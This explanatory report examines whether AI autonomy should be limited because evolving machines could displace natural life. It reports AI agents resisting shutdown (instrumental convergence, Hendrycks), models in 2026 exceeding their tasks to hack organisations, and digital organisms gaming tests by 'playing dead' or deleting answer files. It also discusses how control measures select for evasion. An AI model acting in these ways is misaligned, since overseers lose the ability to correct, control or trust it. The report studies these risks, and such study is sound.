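# Should AI autonomy and general intelligence be limited because machines could displace natural life?

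## The argument and its terms

Some biologists, philosophers and AI researchers argue that machines could one day crowd out people and other living things, and that developers should therefore limit how independently AI systems act and how broad their abilities become. They are concerned about artificial agents, which are AI systems that take many steps to pursue a goal rather than only answering questions. Agents that could copy themselves and keep themselves running might compete with plants, animals and people for energy, land and materials. Others reply that people will keep control of how AI reproduces, or that controllable tools can provide the benefits without the danger. A few think it would be no loss if machines inherited the world.

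Several events in 2026 revived this old question. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* that AI able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. In July, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and hacked into other organisations. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. ABC News reported the disclosures and the warning in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), and noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the July cases. Hacking a software company is also very different from destroying a forest. The incidents are relevant to whether agents stay within the tasks people give them, which is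 only one step in the argument.

### Butler's letter and Erewhon

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman who, according to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*, got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in the colony. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals. He thought people were creating their own successors and would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

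Readers have never agreed on how seriously Butler meant this, but two of his remarks still frame the debate. One is that human choice acts on machines as natural selection acts on animals, because people keep the useful designs and drop the rest. The other is that machines depend on people to reproduce, so that if mankind died out the machines would be "as badly off or even worse". Butler nevertheless ends his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

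Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagines a country that acted on the advice. A scholar there writes a treatise against machines. He answers the objection that they have no reproductive system by saying that nobody denies red clover has one, though it cannot reproduce without the bumblebee. People could play the bumblebee's part for machines. He admits that humans without any machines would die out in six weeks, so he asks only for the destruction of the last 300 years' improvements. A rival replies that machines are only extra limbs, and that a spade is a longer forearm. The scholar wins the argument. After years of dispute over a mangle popular with washerwomen, the Erewhonians destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a period just long enough to include the mangle. The civil war that follows is said to have killed half the population.

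### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural life | Organisms descended from Earth's biological lineage, humans included | The wheat, the yeast and the baker, but not the oven |
| Biosphere | All living things on Earth together with the air, water and land they depend on and help to maintain | A garden pond on the scale of a planet: the fish, the weed that gives off oxygen, and the water |
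| Displacement | The shrinking or loss of natural life because machines take the resources or change the conditions it needs | A meadow that becomes a car park |
| Autonomy | The degree to which a system acts without a person approving or directing its steps | A satnav suggests the turn; a driverless taxi takes it |
| General intelligence | Competence across most of the tasks people can do, as opposed to skill in one field | An office assistant who can write a letter, chase an invoice and plan a trip, where a chess program can only play chess |
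| Tool AI | AI built to stay under human direction, by limiting its autonomy, its generality or both | Software that marks suspicious spots on a scan and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor |

Displacement needs no hostility. Nobody who paves a meadow has anything against grass.

A system can have autonomy without generality, and vice versa. A thermostat runs all winter without anyone approving its decisions, but it can do almost nothing else. A chatbot that drafts text on any subject without sending anything is general but has little autonomy.

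This report defines natural life by descent because biologists have no agreed definition of life. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, counts five families of definitions, from systems that maintain their own order by consuming free energy to systems capable of Darwinian evolution, and finds that language models fit them better than one might expect. A machine might one day count as alive under some of these definitions, but it would still not be natural life by descent, and whether that difference should matter is a question of value.

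### What natural selection requires

Darwin's theory came out of the study of animals and plants, but its conditions are abstract. The summary that biologists cite most often, in the judgement of Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, comes from Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
- Differences in reproduction: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
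- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Nothing on the list mentions cells, genes or chemistry. Lewontin pointed out that it specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. He also described experiments in which RNA molecules evolved without any organism, in a mixture of an enzyme and raw ingredients. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, a mixture that starts with equal numbers of each has about 1,450 mutants for every original after 41 minutes.

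Natural selection does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Machines could therefore evolve without taking resources from anything else, so proving that they evolve would not prove that they displace natural life.

Software can fail the conditions too. As Hintze observes, a language model that copies its own file makes exact copies, which multiply without evolving because they don't vary. Hintze therefore built small models that reproduce differently. Each writes out a short program, and the program trains a new model to write out the same program, with occasional errors. In three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and the rest had fatal errors. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, to the program. One model with a typo in a comment survived,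 and all 20 of its offspring inherited the typo. In further experiments, selection made such models better at copying themselves.

So a language model can meet all three conditions. But the model in the first of these experiments had about 1.2 million parameters, some 500 times fewer than one of the smallest ready-made language models. Hintze judges Butler's scenario, in which lineages of large models compete for computing power and energy, "still far off".

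### Where self-interest could come from

Here, a machine is "self-interested" if it acts to preserve or spread itself, as a flu virus does, whether or not it feels or wants anything. Such behaviour could arise in at least three ways, which writers on the subject often fail to distinguish.

Selection is one way machines could displace natural life. Variants that spread faster become more common, even if nobody intends it. A lawn mowed every week, for example, fills up with plants that flower below the blade. Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), expects something similar of AI agents in a competitive market. In his account, companies and governments adopt whichever agents beat their rivals' agents, and the agents that propagate best tend to deceive, gather influence and keep people from switching them off.

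A machine with no evolutionary history could arrive at the same behaviour by reasoning. The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that a few intermediate goals, including survival, help with almost any final goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It cannot play when it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that copies of a chess robot in many places would make the loss of any one less serious, and that more computing power, or money for chess books and tutors, would improve its play. If the thesis is sound, it covers copying and gathering resources as well as survival.

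Philosophers dispute how much follows. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent usually has several goals, and that an action that serves one may not serve them all. For example, if an assistant's goals are to book a train ticket and to stop when its owner tells it to, resisting the stop button would serve the first goal but defeat the second. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to work out what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would favour, and finds biases towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance. But a bias is weaker than a drive towards catastrophe, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading arguments do not establish such a drive.

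*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of the instrumental convergence thesis that needs no assumption about which goals are common. If a goal takes time, shutting the agent down early makes it less successful, whatever the goal is. The paper concedes, however, that knowing the direction of this effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Let *g* be the amount by which staying on improves an agent's prospects, and *c* the total disadvantage of resisting shutdown, including whatever weight the agent gives to obeying people. The agent resists when *g* > *c*. Instrumental convergence shows at most that *g* is above zero. The size of *c* depends on how people train the agent and what safeguards they put around it.

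Organisms have an interest in staying alive. A cat must eat or die, and everything else it does depends on that. Biological agency here means the agency of a system whose first task is to maintain itself. Present AI agents lack it because, as *Self-Concern Across Scales* observes, they do not age or die, and designers choose what counts as fitness for them.

These sources need different remedies. Controlling copying would block selection but would not stop a single agent that concludes by reasoning that it should resist shutdown. Training agents to accept shutdown would help with that agent, but if copies vary and spread, selection could undo the training. Neither measure would be enough for a machine designed from the start to keep itself alive.

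### The argument in six steps

The case for limits runs as follows.

1. People can build agents that copy and sustain themselves.
2. Such agents would come to act for their own continuation.
3. They would need resources that living things need.
4. They could win the competition for those resources.
5. The loss of natural life would be grave.
6. Limits on autonomy and general intelligence would prevent that loss at acceptable cost.

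Steps 1 to 4 are predictions, and their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it, ends up with 24 percent for all four together. That person thinks displacement by this route is unlikely, even though each step is likely, but may still consider 24 percent far too high a risk. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) reason similarly. They invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that policy should be based on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. But the principle covers only cost-effective measures, so anyone who invokes it still has to argue for step 6.

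Some people who take evolution seriously doubt step 1. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* holds that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. The two sides mean different things by replication, since a program that copies itself onto someone else's computer has not made a computer. Hintze thinks the stricter standard is unfair because a virus also borrows its host's machinery and no organism builds itself from nothing. Borrowed machinery is enough for a program to spread but not to outlast the people who run the power stations, as Butler recognized.

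Those who expect AI to stay domesticated dispute step 2. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry grants that AI systems evolve through some form of selection but denies that this alone makes them selfish. Whether they become selfish, he writes, depends entirely on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

Step 3 deserves more attention than it gets. Hintze says that no one can tell whether machines would share a niche with humans, though the competition for chips and energy has arguably begun. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers the possibility that humans and AI might become parts of one larger evolutionary individual. They would then not be rivals in the ordinary sense, but their union would not protect the rest of natural life.

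On step 4, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues by analogy that chimpanzees, given the choice, should be careful about building humans. It calls this argument suggestive but "far from airtight", because people will control many aspects of how they build new agents. Great intelligence may not be necessary. *Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do, though such harm would still be much less than displacing natural life.

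The succession view differs from the rest at step 5, since its holders may accept all four predictions and welcome the result. Butler's letter also sketches their case, describing machines that are free of greed, envy and shame and look after people as kindly as people look after dogs, but his Erewhonian scholar finds the prospect horrifying.

### The two jobs of the tool argument

One objection to step 6 is that limits would give up what AI can do for medicine and science. Defenders of tool AI reply that most of those benefits do not need an autonomous agent. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) holds that tools can be extremely capable as long as no system combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues for a "scientist AI" that helps with discovery but does not act as an agent.

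Other people would ban AI altogether, as Butler's letter proposed doing with all machines. Supporters of narrower limits reply that the danger lies in particular traits, so a total ban would also eliminate software that reads medical scans, without adding any safety.

It is hard to build a tool that can find the cures people want without bringing it close to being an agent. Such a tool has to be broad and clever, and each added ability leaves less for someone to add to turn it into an agent. Defenders of limits also disagree about what to restrict. A scientist AI might work across every field, which a limit on generality would forbid, while a warehouse robot that works all night unsupervised would meet that limit but violate one on autonomy. The Erewhonians in Samuel Butler's novel banned machines by date of invention, which is easy to check but has little to do with danger. Limits on autonomy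 and generality target the danger itself, but compliance is harder to check.

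## The case from natural selection

People who argue for limits on evolutionary grounds think that natural selection, rather than developers, may ultimately determine what AI is like. Most of this case comes from two works. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research group, starts from competition between companies and between armies. *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, starts from how organisms and simple computer programs have evolved.

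### Competition between companies and armies

Hendrycks describes a hypothetical scenario in which companies begin by giving AI agents small jobs, such as writing emails, and check the results carefully. After months without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. A firm whose agent has run good advertising campaigns for a year stops describing each campaign and simply asks for another one. Later the firm gives the agent access to a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to delegate this much lose business to their competitors.

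Firms also give their agents different rules. One firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, as well as some things that are profitable but illegal, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and to spread. But if courts regularly bankrupted firms whose agents broke the law, the law-abiding agent would spread instead.

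War makes the pressure worse. In one of his examples, commanders believe they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of their weapons if they give them more autonomy, but will certainly be defeated if they refuse and the enemy goes ahead. They may take the risk even though losing control could kill everybody on both sides.

Hendrycks expects competition to reward some harmless traits, such as accuracy and efficiency, because people like them. But agents that only appear useful will also spread, as will agents that are hard to remove. If an office has two AI systems and its payroll and door locks depend on only one of them, it will keep that one when it has to cut costs, even if no one designed the system to resist shutdown.

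He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. At each step, developers got better performance from programs they understood less. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself by playing millions of games, and its makers could not tell from its code why it chose a move. Language models then had abilities that their developers had neither planned nor noticed before release.

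"Selfish" has a very broad meaning in this argument. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish, whatever its makers intended. By that standard the combine harvester was also selfish, because it spread at the expense of farm labourers, yet it posed no risk of taking control from people. Defining the word this broadly makes it easier to show that selfish AI will spread, but harder to show that its spread would be a catastrophe.

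Another of his examples is the web browser. Developers build each browser on earlier ones, and users keep the versions they like. Internet Explorer once dominated, but it lost its users as more websites failed to work in it. People did the selecting in this case, and they got better browsers as a result. The example therefore supports the claim that software evolves, but not the claim that it evolves against its users.

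### Why loyalty to humans would not evolve

Animals do help each other. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and argues that they would lead AI systems to help one another but not people.

Reciprocity works as long as both sides have something to offer. A bat that goes hungry tonight may have food to share next week. But people seldom cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to give in return, and he thinks an AI far more capable than any human would have similarly little reason to cooperate with people.

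According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the loss to the helper. (Hendrycks prints the inequality the wrong way round, but his argument needs this version.) For full siblings *r* is one half, so a gene for helping a brother spreads if he gains more than twice what the helper loses. For identical copies of a program *r* is 1, so helping spreads whenever the benefit exceeds the loss. Between a program and a person *r* is 0, so no benefit to the person is large enough to make helping spread.

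Selection between groups favors groups of helpers over groups of cheats. It would protect people only if groups that include people did better than groups of AI systems alone.

Hendrycks also thinks it would be folly to bet the future on a very intelligent AI working out for itself that it ought to be good. That would keep people safe only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them. A utilitarian AI, for instance, might decide that humans use space and energy that could support more pleasure in machines.

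This argument holds only if no one is selecting AI systems for loyalty. A sheepdog isn't related to the shepherd, but it works for him all day because generations of shepherds bred the dogs that did.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

The pace of evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years. A human generation takes decades, but Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI could pass in a few minutes.

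To see how much this matters, take two variants of an AI agent that differ only in that one leaves 5 percent more copies per generation. At the start there is 1 of the faster kind for every 999 of the slower. Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.05, so after *t* generations it is 1.05^*t* / 999. The two kinds are level when 1.05^*t* = 999, which gives

*t* = ln(999) / ln(1.05) ≈ 142 generations.

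The change is hard to notice for most of that time. After 95 generations, two-thirds of the way through, the faster variant still makes up only about 9 percent of the population.

| Extra copies per generation | Generations to reach half | If a generation lasts an hour | If it lasts a week | If it lasts 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 694 | 29 days | 13 years | 17,000 years |
| 5% | 142 | 6 days | 2.7 years | 3,500 years |
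| 20% | 38 | 1.6 days | 9 months | 950 years |
| 100% | 10 | 10 hours | 10 weeks | 250 years |

Even a variant that starts as one in a million, with the same 5 percent advantage, needs only twice as many generations, 283.

It isn't obvious what counts as a generation for AI. Someone can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute, but training a large new model takes months. So evolution at one generation per hour would have to work on instructions and small adjustments rather than whole models.

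The calculation also assumes that every copy inherits the full advantage, that the advantage stays the same however common the variant becomes, and that numbers are large enough for luck to even out. Luck matters most at the start. If the faster variant begins as a single agent rather than 1,000 in a million, its line will die out by chance about nine times in ten. The calculation also does not predict the size of the population.

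Above all, it assumes that nobody interferes. Deleting 5 percent of the faster agents each generation would cancel their advantage, since 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1, but whoever does this must be able to tell the faster agents from the slower ones.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* is largely about whether people will be able to interfere in this way. Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two settings in which this could happen.

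In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and which variants to copy, as farmers do when breeding cattle. Some AI research already works like this. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, The Brighter Side of News' account of the paper, mentions Promptbreeder, which varies the instructions people give to a language model and keeps the ones that work best. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning.

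In the ecosystem scenario, AI variants compete in an open environment without anyone setting the selection criteria. Variants that persist, take resources or get around restrictions become more common. Müller and colleagues regard selfish behaviour as the default outcome. They think catastrophe is less likely while people act as breeders, but they doubt that breeders would stay in control.

One reason AI could be harder to control than livestock is that developers select for intelligence, which also helps a system deceive people and escape from them. Farmers could select sheep for thicker wool for thousands of years without losing control of them, because thicker wool doesn't help a sheep escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's own institute, this is the main difference between breeding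 animals and breeding AI.

Another reason is that breeders have to judge a complex system by what it does. Müller and colleagues argue in their reply to Boudry that tests of behavior can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). At that rate, a system that handles a million tasks a day could fail about 300 times a day, even if it behaves exactly as it did in the tests.

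Müller and colleagues also argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for traits that defeat it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If security staff delete 99 percent of an agent's unauthorised copies but only 98 percent of a new variant's, the variant's copies survive at twice the rate, 2 percent against 1 percent. The variant then grows from 1 in 1,000 to half the population in about 10 generations.

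That share is alarming, but the number of surviving agents may be very small. If each survivor makes fewer than 50 copies, the variant dies out along with the rest, because on average less than one copy survives. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports the team's view that human control of AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". On this arithmetic, however, control only has to keep every variant below replacement, just as vaccinators eradicated smallpox without reaching every person. But software is so easy to copy that even this might require nearly perfect control.

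The two scenarios are hard to separate in practice. When a company publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, thousands of people may alter it and share the results. Each of them chooses like a breeder, but no one controls the overall process. Müller and colleagues think such decentralised development makes the ecosystem scenario plausible, while Boudry thinks AI is still firmly domesticated. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but object that regulators could not apply it without a measurable test of when a system is evolvable enough to need controls.

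### What evolved in small digital worlds

Researchers have run evolution inside computers for decades, and Müller and colleagues rely on the results. The best-known example is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware around 1990. Ray complained in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that biology had studied only one instance of life, the one on Earth, and he wanted another. His *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a world in which processor time takes the place of energy and computer memory takes the place of material.

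Ray wrote a single ancestor program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. He made the copying unreliable, so that offspring varied, and had the system remove the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. He set no goal, but shorter programs soon appeared because they took less time to copy. The University of Delaware Messenger reported that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

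Then parasites evolved. A Tierran program found its own routines by searching for a matching pattern of instructions, and the search could end in a neighbour's code. A program that had lost its copying routine could therefore run its neighbour's, and because it was shorter, it took less processor time to copy. Some hosts evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved ways to overcome it. Hyper-parasites appeared that captured the parasites' processor time. Groups of identical programs began to share code, and cheating programs exploited them. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that Ray had expected to tinker for perhaps years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies formed the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

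Tierra was an ecosystem as *Evolvable AI* uses the term. Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a researcher who had complete control over reproduction still lost it for a while. Charles Ofria was working with self-copying programs that ran faster if they performed certain tasks. He wanted to stop them from getting faster so that he could study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady at first but then began to rise.

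The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared, in effect "playing dead". Ofria then used the same random inputs in the test as in the normal environment, but copying rates kept rising because programs evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could outbreed its rivals. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked copying rates down each line of descent and deleted programs mid-run if they would have outpaced their ancestors.

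This is the most worrying result in the collection for anyone who hopes to control AI by testing it before release. The programs had almost no intelligence and no concept of a test, but selection favoured whatever passed, and behaving differently during the test was one way to pass. The result is also reassuring, because Ofria eventually succeeded. But he could see every program and delete any of them immediately, which nobody can do with software that has spread across other people's computers.

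Selection can also go wrong when people are trying to breed something useful. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, favours candidates that pass the most tests. Researchers once gave it a broken sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another case, the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, leaving nothing to compare, so it and all the other candidates received perfect scores. The researchers were able to fix both problems because the failures were easy to see once somebody looked.

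Current performance does not reliably predict new abilities either. In Avida, another digital world, programs copy themselves instruction by instruction and run faster when they perform logical tasks. Richard Lenski and colleagues studied how programs evolved to perform the hardest task, telling whether two numbers were equal. About half the populations succeeded, each in a different way. In two cases, a mutation on the path to success had first cut the program's fitness by half, which would have made the program look unpromising at the time.

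These experiments show that parasitism and the evasion of tests can evolve without intelligence and without anyone intending them. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen with real AI. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, and did not count the uneventful runs. Ray had designed Tierra's instructions so that programs with random changes would often still work, whereas a random change to ordinary software usually breaks it. Tierra also had no customers who could stop using a program that annoyed them. Its parasites depended on their hosts, so they could not replace them entirely.

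Digital evolution can also stall. When researchers let programs evolve their own mutation rate, the rate fell to zero because most mutations are harmful in the short run, and the programs stopped adapting. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* describes grids of cells that run on small neural networks. In one run of 1,000 generations, cells kept dying and making room for new ones. In another, the grid filled up and settled into stable colonies. A digital world that supports evolution may therefore not produce increasingly formidable programs.

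### Inherited skills and borrowed code

Modern AI has ways around such dead ends that the programs in Tierra lacked. Software can easily pass on traits it acquires, as the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought organisms did. A blacksmith's daughter is not born with the muscles her father built at the forge, but if an agent learns to read messy invoices, its owner can save the change, and every later copy starts with the skill. The Brighter Side of News lists several ways to do this, including adapters, which are small add-on sets of parameters, and merges, which combine several models into one.

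AI can also borrow what it needs, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that Müller and colleagues draw this parallel because a language model could predict what it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that does the job and build it in. They also compare this to cancer, which can take over growth programs already in the body's genes.

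Combining traits can make them spread faster. Suppose two variants each leave 5 percent more copies, one because it is cheaper to run and the other because users prefer it. If the two effects multiply, a merged model has a 10.25 percent advantage and grows from 1 in 1,000 to half the population in 71 generations, compared with 142 for either variant alone. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement, Steels called the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming."

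However, people can also use these shortcuts in inheritance. A company that finds a dangerous behaviour in its model can correct every copy on its own servers overnight, whereas vets could not vaccinate every fox in Europe that quickly. Fast inheritance favours whoever controls the copying, so it is a threat mainly in the ecosystem scenario, where no one controls it.

### Why the danger might come early

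Much of the public debate about AI risk concerns the point at which machines match or surpass human intelligence. Müller and colleagues expect trouble before then. Boudry disagrees with them about how close that trouble is, but he also complains in Quillette that the debate focuses too narrowly on that point. The main example Müller and colleagues give is rabies, a virus with five genes and no brain that changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread. A parasite can exploit a host's weakness without being cleverer than the host, and people have many weaknesses. The Brighter Side of News mentions the human appetite for sugar, as well as the desire for affection and attention, which language models can already exploit.

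Rabies harms mammals without displacing them. It kills nearly every animal that develops symptoms, but mammals have survived, and a parasite that wiped out its hosts would die out too.

Cyanobacteria are a better model of displacement. These microbes evolved a form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which over time made much of the planet hostile to the organisms already living there. The cyanobacteria were no more intelligent than the microbes they displaced. But microbes that live without oxygen survived in places such as mud and the guts of cows, and the oxygen later made animals possible. Müller and colleagues can fairly use the case to show that a successful replicator may transform the conditions of life by accident. The case also shows that displaced organisms need not disappear completely, though people facing displacement would find little comfort in that.

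They also argue that because AI and humanity share resources, an efficient self-replicator will eventually divert resources vital to human survival. This is the weakest step in the argument. Computer worms have spread on their own since the 1980s, using other people's machines and electricity, without causing food shortages. Worms are not a fair test because they don't evolve, but even an evolving replicator would have to grow a great deal before it competed with agriculture for resources.

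### A new major transition

The subtitle of *Evolvable AI* is "Threats of a new major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith made the idea of major transitions famous in a 1995 book. They meant the few events that changed how living things store and pass on information, such as the origin of language. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* explains that some of these events also created a new kind of individual, so that selection began to act on a larger whole. For example, cells that once lived and reproduced separately became parts of animals, in which nearly all cells support a body that reproduces as a unit.

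Müller and colleagues see early signs of such a change in AI. People can store a model's learned abilities and recombine them in new ways, and teams of agents are starting to work as units. They suggest that if the change were completed, the result might deserve the name "Life 2.0". Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could then "replace or at least dominate humans".

Some earlier transitions in evolution may have led to cooperation. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) proposes a model of the origin of life in which the first genetic elements were selfish passengers inside primitive cells. In this model, they became partners once their copying was tied to the division of the cell, because a passenger that ruined its cell could no longer leave descendants. By analogy, AI whose copying depended on human welfare might evolve to protect it. But many great transitions also involved a loss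 of autonomy, as the German science news service idw noted in announcing a paper by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg on a merger of humans and AI. For example, the bacteria that became part of larger cells, where they now supply energy, can no longer live on their own. In a merger with AI, people might end up in that position.

Müller and colleagues do not think that AI has completed a major transition. According to The Brighter Side of News, they say it has yet to achieve open-ended evolution, which companies' deployment policies still restrict, or self-maintenance, since people still supply everything it runs on. A company could change its deployment policy quickly, but for machines to maintain themselves, they would need power stations, mines and chip factories that keep working without people.

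## The case from energy, land and physical needs

A population of machines that ran its own mines, power stations and chip factories would need energy, land and materials, however intelligent it was. Solar panels, for example, shade the grass under them whatever the computers they power are doing. Some writers therefore think the danger lies in what machines need rather than in how intelligent they are.

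### Viruses, bacteria and mussels

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, starts from the difference between a virus and a bacterium. Both carry genetic information, but a bacterium takes in energy, repairs itself and divides, while a virus outside a cell does nothing. Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London, concludes that information alone does not make an agent. He writes that "dumb bacteria kill more people than smart bombs," and thinks people who fear very intelligent software are mistaken about where the danger lies.

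AI textbooks call anything that perceives and acts in an environment an agent. Hossaini's definition, which he adapts from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, asks for much more. An agent in this sense captures energy from its surroundings, uses it to make the compounds that keep it going, and reproduces. Few machines come close:

| | Captures its own energy | Maintains itself | Reproduces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
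| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virus | No | No | Only with a cell's machinery |
| Computer worm | No | No | Only with other people's computers |
| Solar-powered lawnmower | Yes | No | No |

Agency of this kind needs very little thought. Hossaini cites research on bees, which solve counting tasks by flying past a target in a particular pattern, without any concept of number. He also describes a crude robot from 1998 that used a simple neural network to learn to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Its poor eyesight and limited movement helped by simplifying the problem. He argues that if such a robot could produce its own replacements, it could cause widespread harm without intelligence, as smallpox and zebra mussels have done.

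Zebra mussels reached the North American Great Lakes in the 1980s, probably in ships' ballast water. They clogged water pipes and settled on native mussels in such numbers that the natives starved. Smallpox is an odder example because, as a virus, it fails Hossaini's own test for agency. It still killed hundreds of millions of people, so something can do harm without meeting his test. But smallpox, like rabies, could never have outlasted its hosts, so the mussel is the better comparison for displacement. A young mussel can find everything it needs to grow in a lake, whereas machines need materials such as refined silicon that lakes don't contain, so they are still a long way from spreading as mussels do.

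Hossaini wants engineering standards to restrict machines that harvest energy directly from their surroundings because, by his definition, a machine that can't get its own energy can't become the kind of agent he fears.

### Two populations and one resource

Ecologists have a rule that if a single resource limits two populations in the same place, the one that can live on less of it excludes the other.

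To see why, imagine two kinds of algae in a tank where phosphate is the only thing in short supply. Each population changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *N* (*g*(*R*) − *m*),

where *N* is its size, *R* is the amount of phosphate left in the water, *g*(*R*) is the birth rate at that level and *m* is the death rate. A population stops growing when births equal deaths. Suppose the first kind breaks even at 2 units of phosphate per litre and the second at 5. The first goes on growing until only 2 units are left. By then the second has been shrinking for some time, and it goes on shrinking until it is gone. Neither has attacked the other.

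The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause saw much the same thing in the 1930s when he kept two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* on one supply of food, and one of them died out. The equation includes neither intelligence nor appetite, though people who apply the rule to AI tend to overlook the absence of appetite. The rule favours the population that can survive on the fewest resources, and present computers need a lot of them.

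### One square kilometre of sunlight

Most natural life ultimately depends on sunlight, which machines can also use. Sunlight averaging 200 watts per square metre over day, night and the seasons delivers 200 megawatts to a square kilometre.

- Plants that store 1 percent of it keep 2 megawatts.
- Panels that convert 20 percent of it yield 40 megawatts.

Both efficiencies are approximate. A productive crop stores roughly 1 percent of the year's sunlight, and most wild vegetation stores less. Ordinary commercial panels convert about 20 percent or a little more, but a real solar farm leaves gaps between its rows, so it might yield half as much per square kilometre. The comparison also favours the panels because the plants' 2 megawatts excludes the energy they use for their own upkeep, whereas the panels' 40 megawatts includes the energy needed to make, clean and replace them. Even after allowing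 for these differences, panels yield far more energy per square kilometre than plants.

The factor of 20 explains why somebody might want to replace wheat with panels, but wheat under a panel would die because the panel blocks its light. A panel that converted only 0.1 percent of sunlight would block just as much. In competition for light, height matters more than efficiency, which is also why tall trees can suppress the seedlings beneath them.

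Displacement doesn't necessarily follow from this calculation, for several reasons. One is that different resources may limit machines and living things. In the 1970s the ecologist David Tilman grew two species of algae together and found that both survived when phosphate limited one and silicate limited the other. Similarly, nitrogen often limits plant growth, but data centres don't need it and may instead be limited by the supply of chips. Machines and plants do compete where both need the same water or land.

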